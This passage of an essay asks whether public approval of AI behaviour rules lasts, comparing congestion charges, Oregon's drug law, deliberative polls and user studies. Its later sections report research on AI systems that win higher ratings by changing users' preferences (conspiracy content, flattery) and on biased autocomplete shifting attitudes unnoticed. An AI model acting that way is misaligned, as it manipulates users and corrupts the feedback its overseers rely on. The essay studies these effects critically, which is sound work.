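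Driving times in New York fell by 2 to 10 percent, depending on the time and day. People whose commutes had become faster tended to notice, but they were no more likely than others to become supporters. To test whether knowing about the wider effects mattered more, Yang showed randomly chosen participants a simple graphic about travel times on routes that almost none of them used. Among people who had opposed the toll, learning that it had cut driving times raised support by 9 points. They seem to have judged the toll by whether it worked for the city, and many had not known that it did.

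Public support for New York's congestion toll has not yet risen as it did in Stockholm. WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* reported in January 2026 that the political uproar had largely faded, which could mean approval or resignation. Acadia Center's *Congestion Pricing*, an advocacy group's account of the first year, says 57 percent of city residents want the toll to continue but does not name the poll.

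### Accepting a rule on its first day

Stockholm's drivers had months to see what the congestion charge did, but the psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for changes of opinion that came too quickly for anyone to have learned much. She theorized that people rationalize a situation they feel stuck with, playing up the good and playing down the bad, and that they do this more once the situation begins.

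The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes Laurin's three field studies. In San Francisco, she used Facebook advertisements to recruit people for a survey about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban took effect were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before.

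The second study followed smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Participants estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, then answered again shortly before or shortly after the ban began. Those who answered after it began reported having done less of their smoking in the banned places than they had first estimated, while those who answered before it began did not change their estimates. The smokers had apparently made the ban seem less of a loss by revising their memories, but this is only indirect evidence about whether they approved of it.

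In the third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes towards his presidency became more favorable once he had taken office, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. The change seemed to depend on how real his presidency now felt to them.

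Laurin's results resemble immune neglect, the failure to foresee one's own psychological defenses. They also show why rising support doesn't always mean a rule is working. A bad rule should lose support if people learn from experience, but it could gain as much as a good one if people rationalize, because they are then responding to the rule's existence rather than its effects. Laurin measured opinion over days, so her studies don't show whether these gains last for months.

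Rationalization alone does not easily explain the Stockholm referendum. The charge had been off for several weeks, and voters could have kept it off for good. Support also kept rising for years after the charge took effect. But if learning were the whole explanation, support should have risen much more among people who thought the charge worked. In New York, Yang's experiment shows that information can change minds, but some of the rise in the first month could also be rationalization.

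### Oregon's reversal

Stockholm's charge and New York's toll both began despite public opposition. Oregon's decriminalization of drugs had public approval at first but later lost it. In November 2020, 58 percent of the state's voters approved Measure 110. From the following February, people caught with small amounts of drugs such as heroin or methamphetamine faced a $100 fine instead of a criminal charge, and they could avoid the fine by calling a hotline for a health screening. The measure also directed cannabis tax revenue to drug treatment and related services.

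Few people called the hotline, and the state was slow to distribute the treatment money. Meanwhile fentanyl, a powerful opioid, was spreading through the drug supply. Overdose deaths rose, and many Portland residents complained about people using drugs in the street. By 2023, majorities in polls favored restoring criminal penalties. In 2024, state legislators made possession a crime again, though they kept much of the funding for treatment.

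This looks like self-undermining feedback. Residents could see drug use on the street, while the main benefits went to people who avoided a criminal record or, eventually, got treatment. But it is less clear what voters were rejecting. Researchers disagree about whether the measure increased overdose deaths, because fentanyl reached Oregon at around the same time. Voters had also approved lighter penalties combined with better treatment, and for much of the period they got only the lighter penalties, so some may still have liked the original plan.

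Oregon is probably a closer match than Stockholm for most surveys about AI, because the rules those surveys produce usually start with broad approval. The public constitution that Huang and colleagues used, for example, consisted of statements that scored well with both clusters of voters. High initial approval leaves few objectors to persuade. If 90 percent of people approve of a rule in advance and half of the remaining 10 percent later come to approve of it, losing one in 18 of the original supporters cancels the gain. Research on policy feedback gives more reason to expect objectors to come to approve than to expect supporters to stay.

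### When support grows

These cases suggest that support grows when a rule brings benefits quickly and people can tell that the rule caused them. Stockholm's traffic fell within weeks, and everyone could see it. Oregon's treatment services took much longer to expand, and most voters would not have seen them. Support is also more likely to grow if people overestimated the rule's drawbacks beforehand, as Stockholm's drivers seem to have done, and if the main parties stop fighting over it. In New York, Hochul and Trump continued to fight over the toll, and in June 2025 three quarters of Republicans still wanted to end it.

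The famous cases may make acceptance look more common than it is, because unpopular plans are often dropped before anyone can get used to them. T&E's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, a 2006 statement by a campaign group, notes that Edinburgh held its vote before starting a charge, and a clear majority rejected it. The group takes this as a sign that trials change minds. It may be right, but nobody knows whether Edinburgh's voters would have come to like the charge after living with it.

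Comparisons with people who did not experience a change are more convincing. *The New York congestion charge* (Carattini, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research on charging households for each bag of garbage. Support increased substantially among people who started paying this way, but did not change in a comparison group that already paid this way. The team planned a similar test of New York's toll, with 4,000 people in the New York area and comparison groups in four other American metropolitan areas, London and Singapore. Half the participants would also read about the results of congestion charges elsewhere, to test whether information can partly substitute for experience.

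### How product rules differ from laws

Stockholm drivers who hated the congestion charge could take the train, but they still lived in the city and pollsters could still ask their opinion. People who hate a chatbot's refusals can switch to a competitor in minutes. They have less need to accept a rule they can escape, so Laurin's kind of rationalization is less likely.

Surveys of current users are misleading when people who object to a rule leave. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 600 approve of a rule and 400 object. If 200 of the objectors leave, approval among the remaining users rises from 60 to 75 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A company that surveyed only its current users could easily mistake this for growing acceptance.

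Users can't always easily escape a rule by switching assistants. An employee may have to use the assistant her company pays for, and some people have months of saved conversations and projects that would be a nuisance to move. When all the major companies have a similar rule, such as refusing to help build a bomb, switching makes little difference. Users in these situations are more like residents under a law and may adapt to a rule similarly.

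Companies can also change a rule overnight. Stockholm's residents knew when the trial would begin and end, and the permanent charge then stayed in place for years. A chatbot's users may have only a few weeks with a rule before an update replaces it, which gives them little time to form habits or notice benefits. Users also have more reason to keep objecting if they think enough complaints will bring back the old behavior. In Stockholm, much of the opposition faded once no party was proposing to abolish the charge.

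Many users won't know that a rule exists, and they can hardly come to accept it, or turn against it, if they don't connect it with what they experience. Yang found that people who were very familiar with New York's toll were more likely to have a definite opinion of it, for or against. Stockholm's drivers received a monthly bill for the charge, but a chatbot's reply doesn't list the rules that shaped it. A user who gets less praise than before may conclude that the new model is colder or worse, without realizing that the company adopted a rule against flattery.

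The benefits of many AI rules are also hard to see. New York's toll has this problem to some extent. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to estimate that the toll raised speeds in the charging zone by 11 percent. It also sped up many trips that never entered the zone. Each of these trips gained only a little, but together they accounted for most of the total benefit to drivers. Most of the benefit therefore went to people who paid nothing and probably didn't notice it. Still, New Yorkers could see emptier streets and read about them in the news.

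A rule against helping with dangerous requests is a harder case for this view because users rarely see its benefits. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose and is refused feels the inconvenience immediately, but if the same rule stops a poisoning in another city, neither she nor the intended victim will ever know. Other rules have benefits that users can see. If an assistant must ask before deleting files, the question will be a nuisance most days, but one day it may save someone's only copy of a report. The evidence from congestion charges gives more reason to expect growing support for the file-deletion rule than for refusals.

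Yang's experiment suggests that companies might win support by telling users what a rule achieves, even if those users don't benefit personally. To do that, a company needs results it can measure and show. A city can compare driving times before and after a toll, but a company would struggle to count the poisonings its refusals have prevented.

Stockholm's residents also voted on whether to keep the charge. Eliasson believes the referendum made the charge more legitimate, after a trial that began with a broken promise. OpenAI's survey gave participants no comparable power, and the company turned down two changes that many of them supported. People may accept a rule more readily when they have had a real chance to reject it. The Stockholm polls can't show whether the vote had this effect, because in the year after it the authorities also brought back the charge and promised to spend the money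 on roads.

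## The view that people approve descriptions, not behavior

According to the third view, someone who ticks "agree" beside "AI should be respectful" has approved a description and has no settled opinion yet of the behaviors it could cover. A respectful chatbot might be unfailingly polite, avoid contradicting people, or trust them to handle being told bluntly that their business plan won't work. If the person later dislikes how the chatbot treats them, they are judging its behavior for the first time rather than changing their mind. Stockholm's residents, by contrast, knew what they were voting on in the congestion charge referendum, because they had recently lived with the charge for seven months.

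On this view, people who approve a rule picture the wrong behavior or none at all. This differs from poor affective forecasting, in which people picture the right behavior but misjudge how it will feel.

### Preferences made on the spot

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws on two ideas from psychology that support this view. One comes from Paul Slovic, who argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it instead of recalling one they already hold. In the best-known evidence, from experiments by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, many people choosing between two bets picked the one with a good chance of a small prize, but set a higher selling price on the one with a small chance of a large prize. If they had held a fixed preference, they would have favored the same bet both times.

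People have settled preferences about familiar things, such as how they take their coffee. They are more likely to form a preference on the spot when a question is unfamiliar or involves a trade-off, and questions about AI behavior rules often have both features.

The other idea is construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people think about distant things in broad terms and close things in detail. Something can be distant because it is far in the future, happens to someone else or is only hypothetical. For example, people might think of a dinner party next spring as a chance to see old friends, but on the afternoon itself they think about chairs, ingredients and nut allergies.

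A survey question about how AI should behave is usually distant in several of these ways. It concerns no particular conversation, and the user may be imaginary. People probably answer by thinking about broad qualities such as honesty. When they later ask an AI a question of their own, they see how long the reply is, how it opens and how many warnings it contains.

People can also agree on a broad word while meaning different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues, in which people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean good-quality output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalized teaching. Some of the people who wrote instructions for PRISM distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which suggests they noticed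 how much a short description leaves out.

A made-up example shows what this could do to a survival rate. Suppose 90 percent of people approve of the rule "keep answers concise." Of these supporters, 60 percent have in mind a reply of about 200 words and 40 percent a reply of about 50. The company builds the 200-word version, and everyone who had wanted something shorter objects when they see it. If the original objectors still object, then:

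support for the behavior = 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

The survival rate is 60 percent, and all the losses come in the first few conversations. If people had underestimated a small annoyance, support would fall over weeks as the annoyance built up. The remedy would also differ, because the company could have discovered this disagreement before building anything by showing people two sample replies.

### What people rewarded in PRISM

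Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test whether the priorities people had set on the survey's sliders predicted which replies they rated highly in the chats. If so, creativity in a reply should raise the ratings of someone who puts creativity above factuality more than it raises other people's. The analysis covers 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 replies.

The team compared only replies to the same message, so a dull question or a generous rater could not distort the results. They also adjusted for which model wrote each reply and where the reply appeared on the screen. They then used software to measure twelve features of the text. Seven stood in for qualities from the survey. For example, the density of numbers and capitalized words stood in for "factual and informative". The other five, including length, were not in the survey.

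The table shows how ratings on the 100-point scale changed with an increase of one standard deviation in some of these features, holding the others constant.

| Feature of the reply | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
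| Coherence | Yes, as fluency | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey hadn't asked about it. Together, the five features the survey left out explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven used as proxies for qualities it asked about.

People's slider settings barely predicted how much weight they gave to the seven text measures. People who cared most about factuality, for example, did not reliably give higher ratings than others to replies full of numbers and names. Across the seven qualities, the average effect of a person's priorities was 0.09 rating points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

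The result changed when the team measured each model's qualities by averaging other participants' ratings of how creative, factual, safe and so on its replies were. People who put creativity high on their list did give relatively higher ratings to models that others had found creative. The average effect was 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 for the text measures in the same kind of analysis. The effect disappeared when the team mismatched the qualities, for instance by testing whether people who valued creativity favored models that others had found safe.

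The stated priorities therefore partly reflected what people wanted in replies. People who asked for creativity wanted a quality that strangers could also recognize. But the effect was small compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst replies in a typical conversation, and the priorities left many details for engineers to settle. Someone who votes for "informative" hasn't said whether they want 60 words or 300. PRISM participants tended to perceive longer replies as more factual and informative, so a company that trained a model to win high ratings for informativeness could end up with one that was mainly long-winded.

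Part of the contrast may come from poor measurement. Counting numbers and capitalized words barely helped predict whether participants would find a reply factual, so people who valued factuality unsurprisingly did not favor replies with more of them. The perception scores also have problems because participants gave them only for the replies they had chosen, and a model that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the rest. After the team removed this general impression of quality from the scores, people's priorities still had an effect, but a smaller one (0.29 points).

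Two other findings are some evidence that people did have opinions about the details. Participants differed fairly consistently in how much they rewarded length, which suggests that some had real tastes the survey missed. Those who had asked in written comments for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations. Asking people about a concrete feature seems to produce a useful answer about that feature.

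If people only form opinions of AI behavior by using it, experienced users' priorities should also match their ratings better than beginners' do. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this, though in late 2023 few people could have had more than a year of practice with chatbots like these. The models date from then too, and PRISM capped the length of their replies. Current models write very differently, so the exact figures, especially the one for length, may no longer hold.

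### Choices and written instructions

People may fail to describe what they want because they have no settled preference or because they can't put their preference into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) used gambles with real money to try to separate these problems.

Their 267 American participants each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with their earlier choices on the screen. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs themselves. The researchers gave one agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, a participant's first 13 choices and gave another only the written instructions. They then checked how often each agent predicted the participant's new choices.

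An agent that knew nothing about the participant was right 65 percent of the time. The written instructions raised this to 71 percent, and the 13 choices raised it to 74 percent. The gap between instructions and choices was less than half a question out of 13, but it was statistically reliable. Two choices from the more difficult pairs could do as well as the instructions, while two easy choices gave 68 percent.

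Ellis and Huang then had Claude write instructions based on each participant's first 13 choices. An agent following these instructions was right 73 percent of the time, about as often as one given the choices themselves. A written description could convey nearly everything the choices did, but most participants didn't write one that good. Their descriptions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

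This counts against the strongest version of the third view. The participants' preferences were stable enough for an AI to predict their later choices from their earlier ones, so many of them had trouble writing their preferences down rather than lacking them. Participants also had little idea which method suited them. When they had to let one of the two agents choose for them, and one was more accurate, they picked the better one 56 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance.

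Instructions worked better than choices for 28 percent of participants, and worse for 46 percent. The study also concerns gambling, where each option has a few clear numbers. A rule such as "be respectful" covers far more situations, and someone who approves of it in a survey usually hasn't just worked through 13 examples. Both differences probably make descriptions of AI behavior less reliable than descriptions of gambles. But Ellis and Huang tested whether people could communicate a preference in one session, so their results don't show whether those preferences would have changed after months with an agent.

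### What deliberation adds

People who favor public deliberation reply that if approval is fragile because people have considered only a phrase, the solution is to give them information, arguments on both sides and concrete cases before asking what they think. Any approval they then give should be about something definite and should last longer.

Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is the most thoroughly studied way of doing this. Researchers first survey a representative sample of the public. Participants then receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups, and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end, they answer the same survey again. A control group usually answers both surveys without joining the discussions.

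Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method in October 2023 to ask how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. Participants rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

Several proposals were versions of the same rule, so their ratings show how much a few words matter. Before the discussions, German participants gave an average rating of 4.14 to the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations to improve a user's experience "even if the user is not informed". The average was 7.35 for the version in which the user would be informed. If people were asked only whether chatbots should use past conversations, they would have to make their own assumption about whether the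 user is informed.

Deliberation widened the gap between ratings of the versions. Compared with the control group, participants lowered their rating of the version in which users don't know about the practice, by 1.15 points in Brazil and 0.60 in the United States. They raised their rating of a version in which users know about it and can delete their chat history, by 0.57 points in Brazil and 0.51 in the United States. This supports the reply, since people seem to have become more sensitive to the conditions attached to a rule.

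Most ratings changed less than this. Of about three dozen proposals, between 4 (in the United States) and 11 (in Spain) had ratings that moved significantly more among participants than in the control group, and chance alone would produce about two per country. Stanford's researchers argue that an opinion that survives a weekend of counterarguments is worth noting. That is reasonable, but the participants were still judging descriptions of the proposals and did not use chatbots built to follow them.

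Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used chatbots with people who had not. The two groups mostly agreed and tended to change their minds in the same direction. The largest gaps were in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to say that people should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. Using chatbots may have made people more permissive, or those who tried them may have already held this view.

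### Whether deliberated opinions last

The best evidence on how long opinions formed through deliberation last comes from politics. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed them and a control group of 844 for more than a year.

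The immediate changes were large. Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. Some opinions shifted by 40 percentage points, including Republicans' views on the toughest immigration measures. Opinion in the control group barely moved.

Ten months later, the researchers asked both groups about the same 26 proposals and combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started. Some differences from their original views remained, but the control group's views had also shifted a little, and the differences largely disappeared when the two groups were compared.

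Some changes have lasted better. In a later deliberation on electoral reform, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 percent over a weekend. But three months later it had fallen to 38 percent, a loss of more than half the gain.

The Dallas weekend did have a lasting effect on how people intended to vote. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, while the control group favored him by 4. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics, and that they stayed engaged after their views on policies had slipped back. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a larger event on climate and energy in 2021. By the end, its 962 participants had changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. The researchers went back to them a year later, partly to see whether deliberation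 had affected how they voted.

Fishkin and colleagues expected some policy opinions to revert and don't think this undermines the method. They argue that a consultation is meant to find out what the public thinks when it has just heard the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. This is a good defense of using the results to advise a government on a decision, but a weaker one of citing them as evidence that users will keep approving of a rule. Most users will never have attended the weekend consultation, and those who did may have forgotten the arguments within months.

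The Dallas participants' opinions drifted back over those ten months even though none of them had lived under the proposals they had judged. So if people who deliberated about an AI rule turned against it a year later, some of the loss of support might have nothing to do with the AI.

### The forums on AI

The 2023 forum on chatbots surveyed participants only twice, before and after the discussions. Between the surveys, the share who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60 to 71 percent in the United States and from 62 to 74 percent in Brazil, with smaller rises in Germany and Spain. But these new users were trying whatever companies offered at the time, often for only a few days, so they were not testing the rules they had discussed.

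At a forum in October 2024, around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey gave their views on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* again describes surveys before and after the event. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70 percent to 84 percent. Participants wanted agents to be open about the tasks they had completed and to ask clarifying questions before producing anything.

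In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. Its purpose, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, was to provide "durable steers" for a fast-changing field. A separate forum on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, involved 550 people from the same two countries. The lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports strong support for letting users control when the devices collect data.

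There appears to be no published survey of participants months after any of these four forums. The lab does run such surveys for other deliberations. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes two rounds of follow-up with young Americans who deliberated about policy in July 2024.

Participants in the November 2025 forum were wary of letting agents handle complex medical or financial tasks. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says they were more open to this with safeguards, such as requiring the user's final approval. This finding would be especially easy to follow up. The rule is fairly concrete, and people who had discussed it for hours presumably understood its purpose. But they may not have settled how often they would want to be asked, or whether they would still read each request properly after approving the first fifty.

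## The view that using AI changes the standards people judge it by

Someone who has approved fifty of an AI agent's requests without a mishap may stop reading them and start to think that agents ask too often. If a researcher then asks him about the rule that agents must seek approval, he may call it unnecessary. He may have learned this from the fifty good outcomes, or he may have got used to clicking "yes" and now judge the rule by how often it interrupts him rather than by the mistakes it could prevent.

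On the fourth view, the second possibility makes later approval weak evidence for a rule and later disapproval weak evidence against it, because the AI has helped shape the standards people judge it by. The shop owner who dreaded criticism came to feel differently about the rule, but her opinion of its merits stayed the same. Here that opinion changes too. Laurin's studies of rationalization suggest that laws may have a similar effect. But unlike a law such as a congestion charge, a chatbot may talk with people every day about their work, their families and even how chatbots should behave.

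### Sour grapes

The best-known account of the general problem is *Sour Grapes*, a 1983 book by the philosopher Jon Elster, reissued in 2016. The title refers to the fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are too sour to eat. Elster calls preferences that people adjust to fit what they can have "adaptive preferences".

Elster was arguing against utilitarians who would judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes does it no harm, since it doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it was sure it couldn't have them, so its indifference can hardly justify keeping them from it. The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which people's preferences could adapt to anything. Any policy would then satisfy them, so their satisfaction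 couldn't help anyone choose between policies. Likewise, if users came to approve of any rule after six months, a company could adopt a rule for or against flattery and later cite equally high approval either way.

Elster's own definition of adaptive preferences is fairly narrow. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he meant an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something one can't have. An example would be a user who misses a chatbot's compliments and decides they were worthless anyway. The definition would not cover a user who gets compliments every day and comes to expect them, because she has given nothing up, but her later approval raises the same doubt.

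Political philosophers have a related worry about governments. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, discusses Bernard Williams's principle that people's acceptance of a justification for power shouldn't be produced by that power. Williams was writing about coercion by states. AI companies can't coerce their users that way, but they control a product that many users consult for advice.

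### When it pays to change the user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. Developers often train an AI system to maximize a reward, a score that stands for how much people like what it does. They usually assume that a given action always earns the same score. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the person's state of mind, *θ*, which includes their beliefs, preferences and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. Leaving out the outside situation, which also matters, the total over *n* steps is:

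total = *R*(*a*₁; *θ*₁) + *R*(*a*₂; *θ*₂) + … + *R*(*a*ₙ; *θ*ₙ)

Here *a* is the AI's action at each step, and *R* is the score the person gives that action in their state of mind at the time.

In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating such material, so he gives the first item −100. But that item turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories at each of *n* steps earns a total of 100 × (*n* − 2), which beats doing nothing from the third step on. Showing them can therefore earn the highest total even if nobody intends for Bob to change.

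The same thing could happen with flattery. Suppose a novelist wants candid comments on her drafts and rates her assistant out of 10 each week. If she uses a candid assistant throughout, she gives it 7 every week. If she uses a flattering one, she gives it 3 for each of the first three weeks. By the fourth week she has come to expect praise, so she gives it 9 from then on and would give a candid one 4. The table shows the totals over twelve weeks.

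| Standard used for the ratings | Candid assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Her original standard throughout | 84 | 36 |
| Whichever standard she holds at the time | 84 | 90 |
| Her later standard throughout | 48 | 108 |

A user might want candor in the first week, then come to prefer flattery after using an assistant that flatters her. She would then approve of that assistant more than she would have approved of a candid one that met her original standard. If a researcher asked her about the rule "do not flatter" only at the end, she would probably object to it.

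Relying on her first opinion would not solve the problem, because people can also be wrong at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. It would keep encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and all of them either rewarded questionable influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious ones allows the AI to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no AI, which for Bob means doing nothing.

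They also point out that the same ratings could look harmless in a different story. If the AI had been persuading Bob to go running, which he hated on the first day and loved from then on, few people would object. His ratings would be identical in both cases, so ratings alone can't show whether a changed standard is an improvement.

### Choosing an AI listener again

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to an AI changes whom people want to talk to next. In two experiments, Americans recalled an emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, so many people didn't get the listener they had chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment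 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

People rated the AI above a human listener only if they had wanted an AI. Yet its replies scored as equally empathetic in an automated check whether or not the person had wanted an AI. People with different wishes apparently judged much the same behavior differently.

Afterwards, participants said whether they would rather discuss their next emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 percent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. A gap appeared whether people had initially wanted an AI or a human.

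Most of the gap seems to come from the human conversations rather than from people warming to the AI. Among people who then talked to the AI, 68 percent had chosen an AI beforehand, and that share barely rose. Among those who then talked to a human, it fell from 62 percent to 45.5. The comparison is rough because the first question offered "another participant" rather than a stranger. Still, people found their human listeners much less judgmental than they had expected, which suggests that many had been wrong about what talking to a stranger would be like.

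Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one answer. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

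| Conversation group | Chose AI | Chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Only the personal and open-ended groups became more likely to choose AI. Everyone used ChatGPT for a month, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference. People were also more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings, though people who wanted that kind of conversation may have prompted it.

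The participants who stayed may not be typical of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many of the others missed surveys or daily tasks, and some of them may have disliked talking to ChatGPT.

More importantly, the study measured which conversation partner people preferred, not whether they approved of a rule. A man who would now rather discuss his divorce with ChatGPT may still believe that chatbots should encourage people to talk to their friends. Participants also reported only whom they would choose, so the study doesn't show whom they later turned to. Still, it shows that a month of use can change what people want from an AI, which is the first step in the fourth view's argument.

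### Whether the standard itself moves

People in these experiments may have kept the same standard for a good listener and only changed their minds about who meets it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing a change in the standard. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

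At the end of the study, people who had used the flattering version of the AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with others, and there was no clear sign that they felt less understood by them. But people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by humans than by the AI, while the gap was 0.13 points for those who used the flattering version. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that flattering AI can "raise the bar" for human relationships.

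If three weeks of flattery from an AI can make people less satisfied with their friends, it might also make them less satisfied with a candid assistant. The researchers did not switch people to another version of the assistant to test this, and the effect on satisfaction with friends was small and came from an exploratory measure.

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM study, found a different pattern in a later study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point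 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more.

This is roughly what adaptation would look like. People's opinions of quite different behavior became more similar, so their later ratings distinguished between the versions less well than their first ones did. The cold versions also became more popular with use, which is good news for anyone proposing a rule against chatbots acting like friends.

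People's interest in AI companionship did not follow their enjoyment of it. After a month, those who had talked to warm versions were about 6 points more interested in having it in future than those who had talked to cold ones. Their belief that AI is actually conscious was also about 5 points higher, which could affect their opinion of a rule against chatbots claiming to have feelings. Among people in a separate study who had only one conversation, neither difference was clear a month later. Shi and colleagues asked about future choices minutes after a single conversation, so some of their 25-point gap might also have faded.

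### Learning or distortion

The obvious reply is that people should change their minds when they learn something. A woman may object to a rule that her assistant must ask before deleting files, then approve of it after being asked saves her report. Her reason for approving is better than her reason for objecting was. Discounting changes like hers would mean relying on whether people approved in advance, when they knew less.

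Signs that separate learning from distortion would therefore help. The easiest to check is whether the person's new beliefs are accurate. The man who approved fifty requests has some basis for his confidence if he was right to approve them all, but not if three were mistakes he never noticed. The shop owner who learned to dismiss her assistant's criticisms would fail this test if most of them were correct.

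Researchers can sometimes measure the accuracy of people's judgments directly. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments in which people judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. Working with a biased AI made their own judgments more biased. But many AI rules are partly a matter of taste. For example, there is no correct answer to how much praise a novelist should want.

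Another sign is whether the new opinion lasts after a break from the AI. If the novelist wants candid comments again after two months without a flattering assistant, her approval of flattery probably depended on getting it every week. A lesson about deleted files should last longer. But this sign can mislead in both directions. The Americans who deliberated in Dallas had good information, but their opinions drifted back within ten months. A desire can also persist without reflecting anything the person learned. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23 percent of participants grew more attached to the AI while liking it less.

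Researchers could also tell people how the AI influenced them and see whether they still hold their new opinion. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn 2011) provides the idea behind this test. It argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because their cause has to stay hidden from the person. The fox in Aesop's fable can't think "I call these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and still sincerely believe they are sour. But someone who deliberately teaches himself to enjoy what he can afford can know why he enjoys it and still enjoy it.

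Telling people about an AI's influence may not undo it. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice the bias or its effect on them. Warning them about the bias, before or after, did not reduce the shift. So if people drop an opinion once they know where it came from, that is fairly good evidence that the opinion was distorted, but if they keep it, that is weaker evidence that they learned something.

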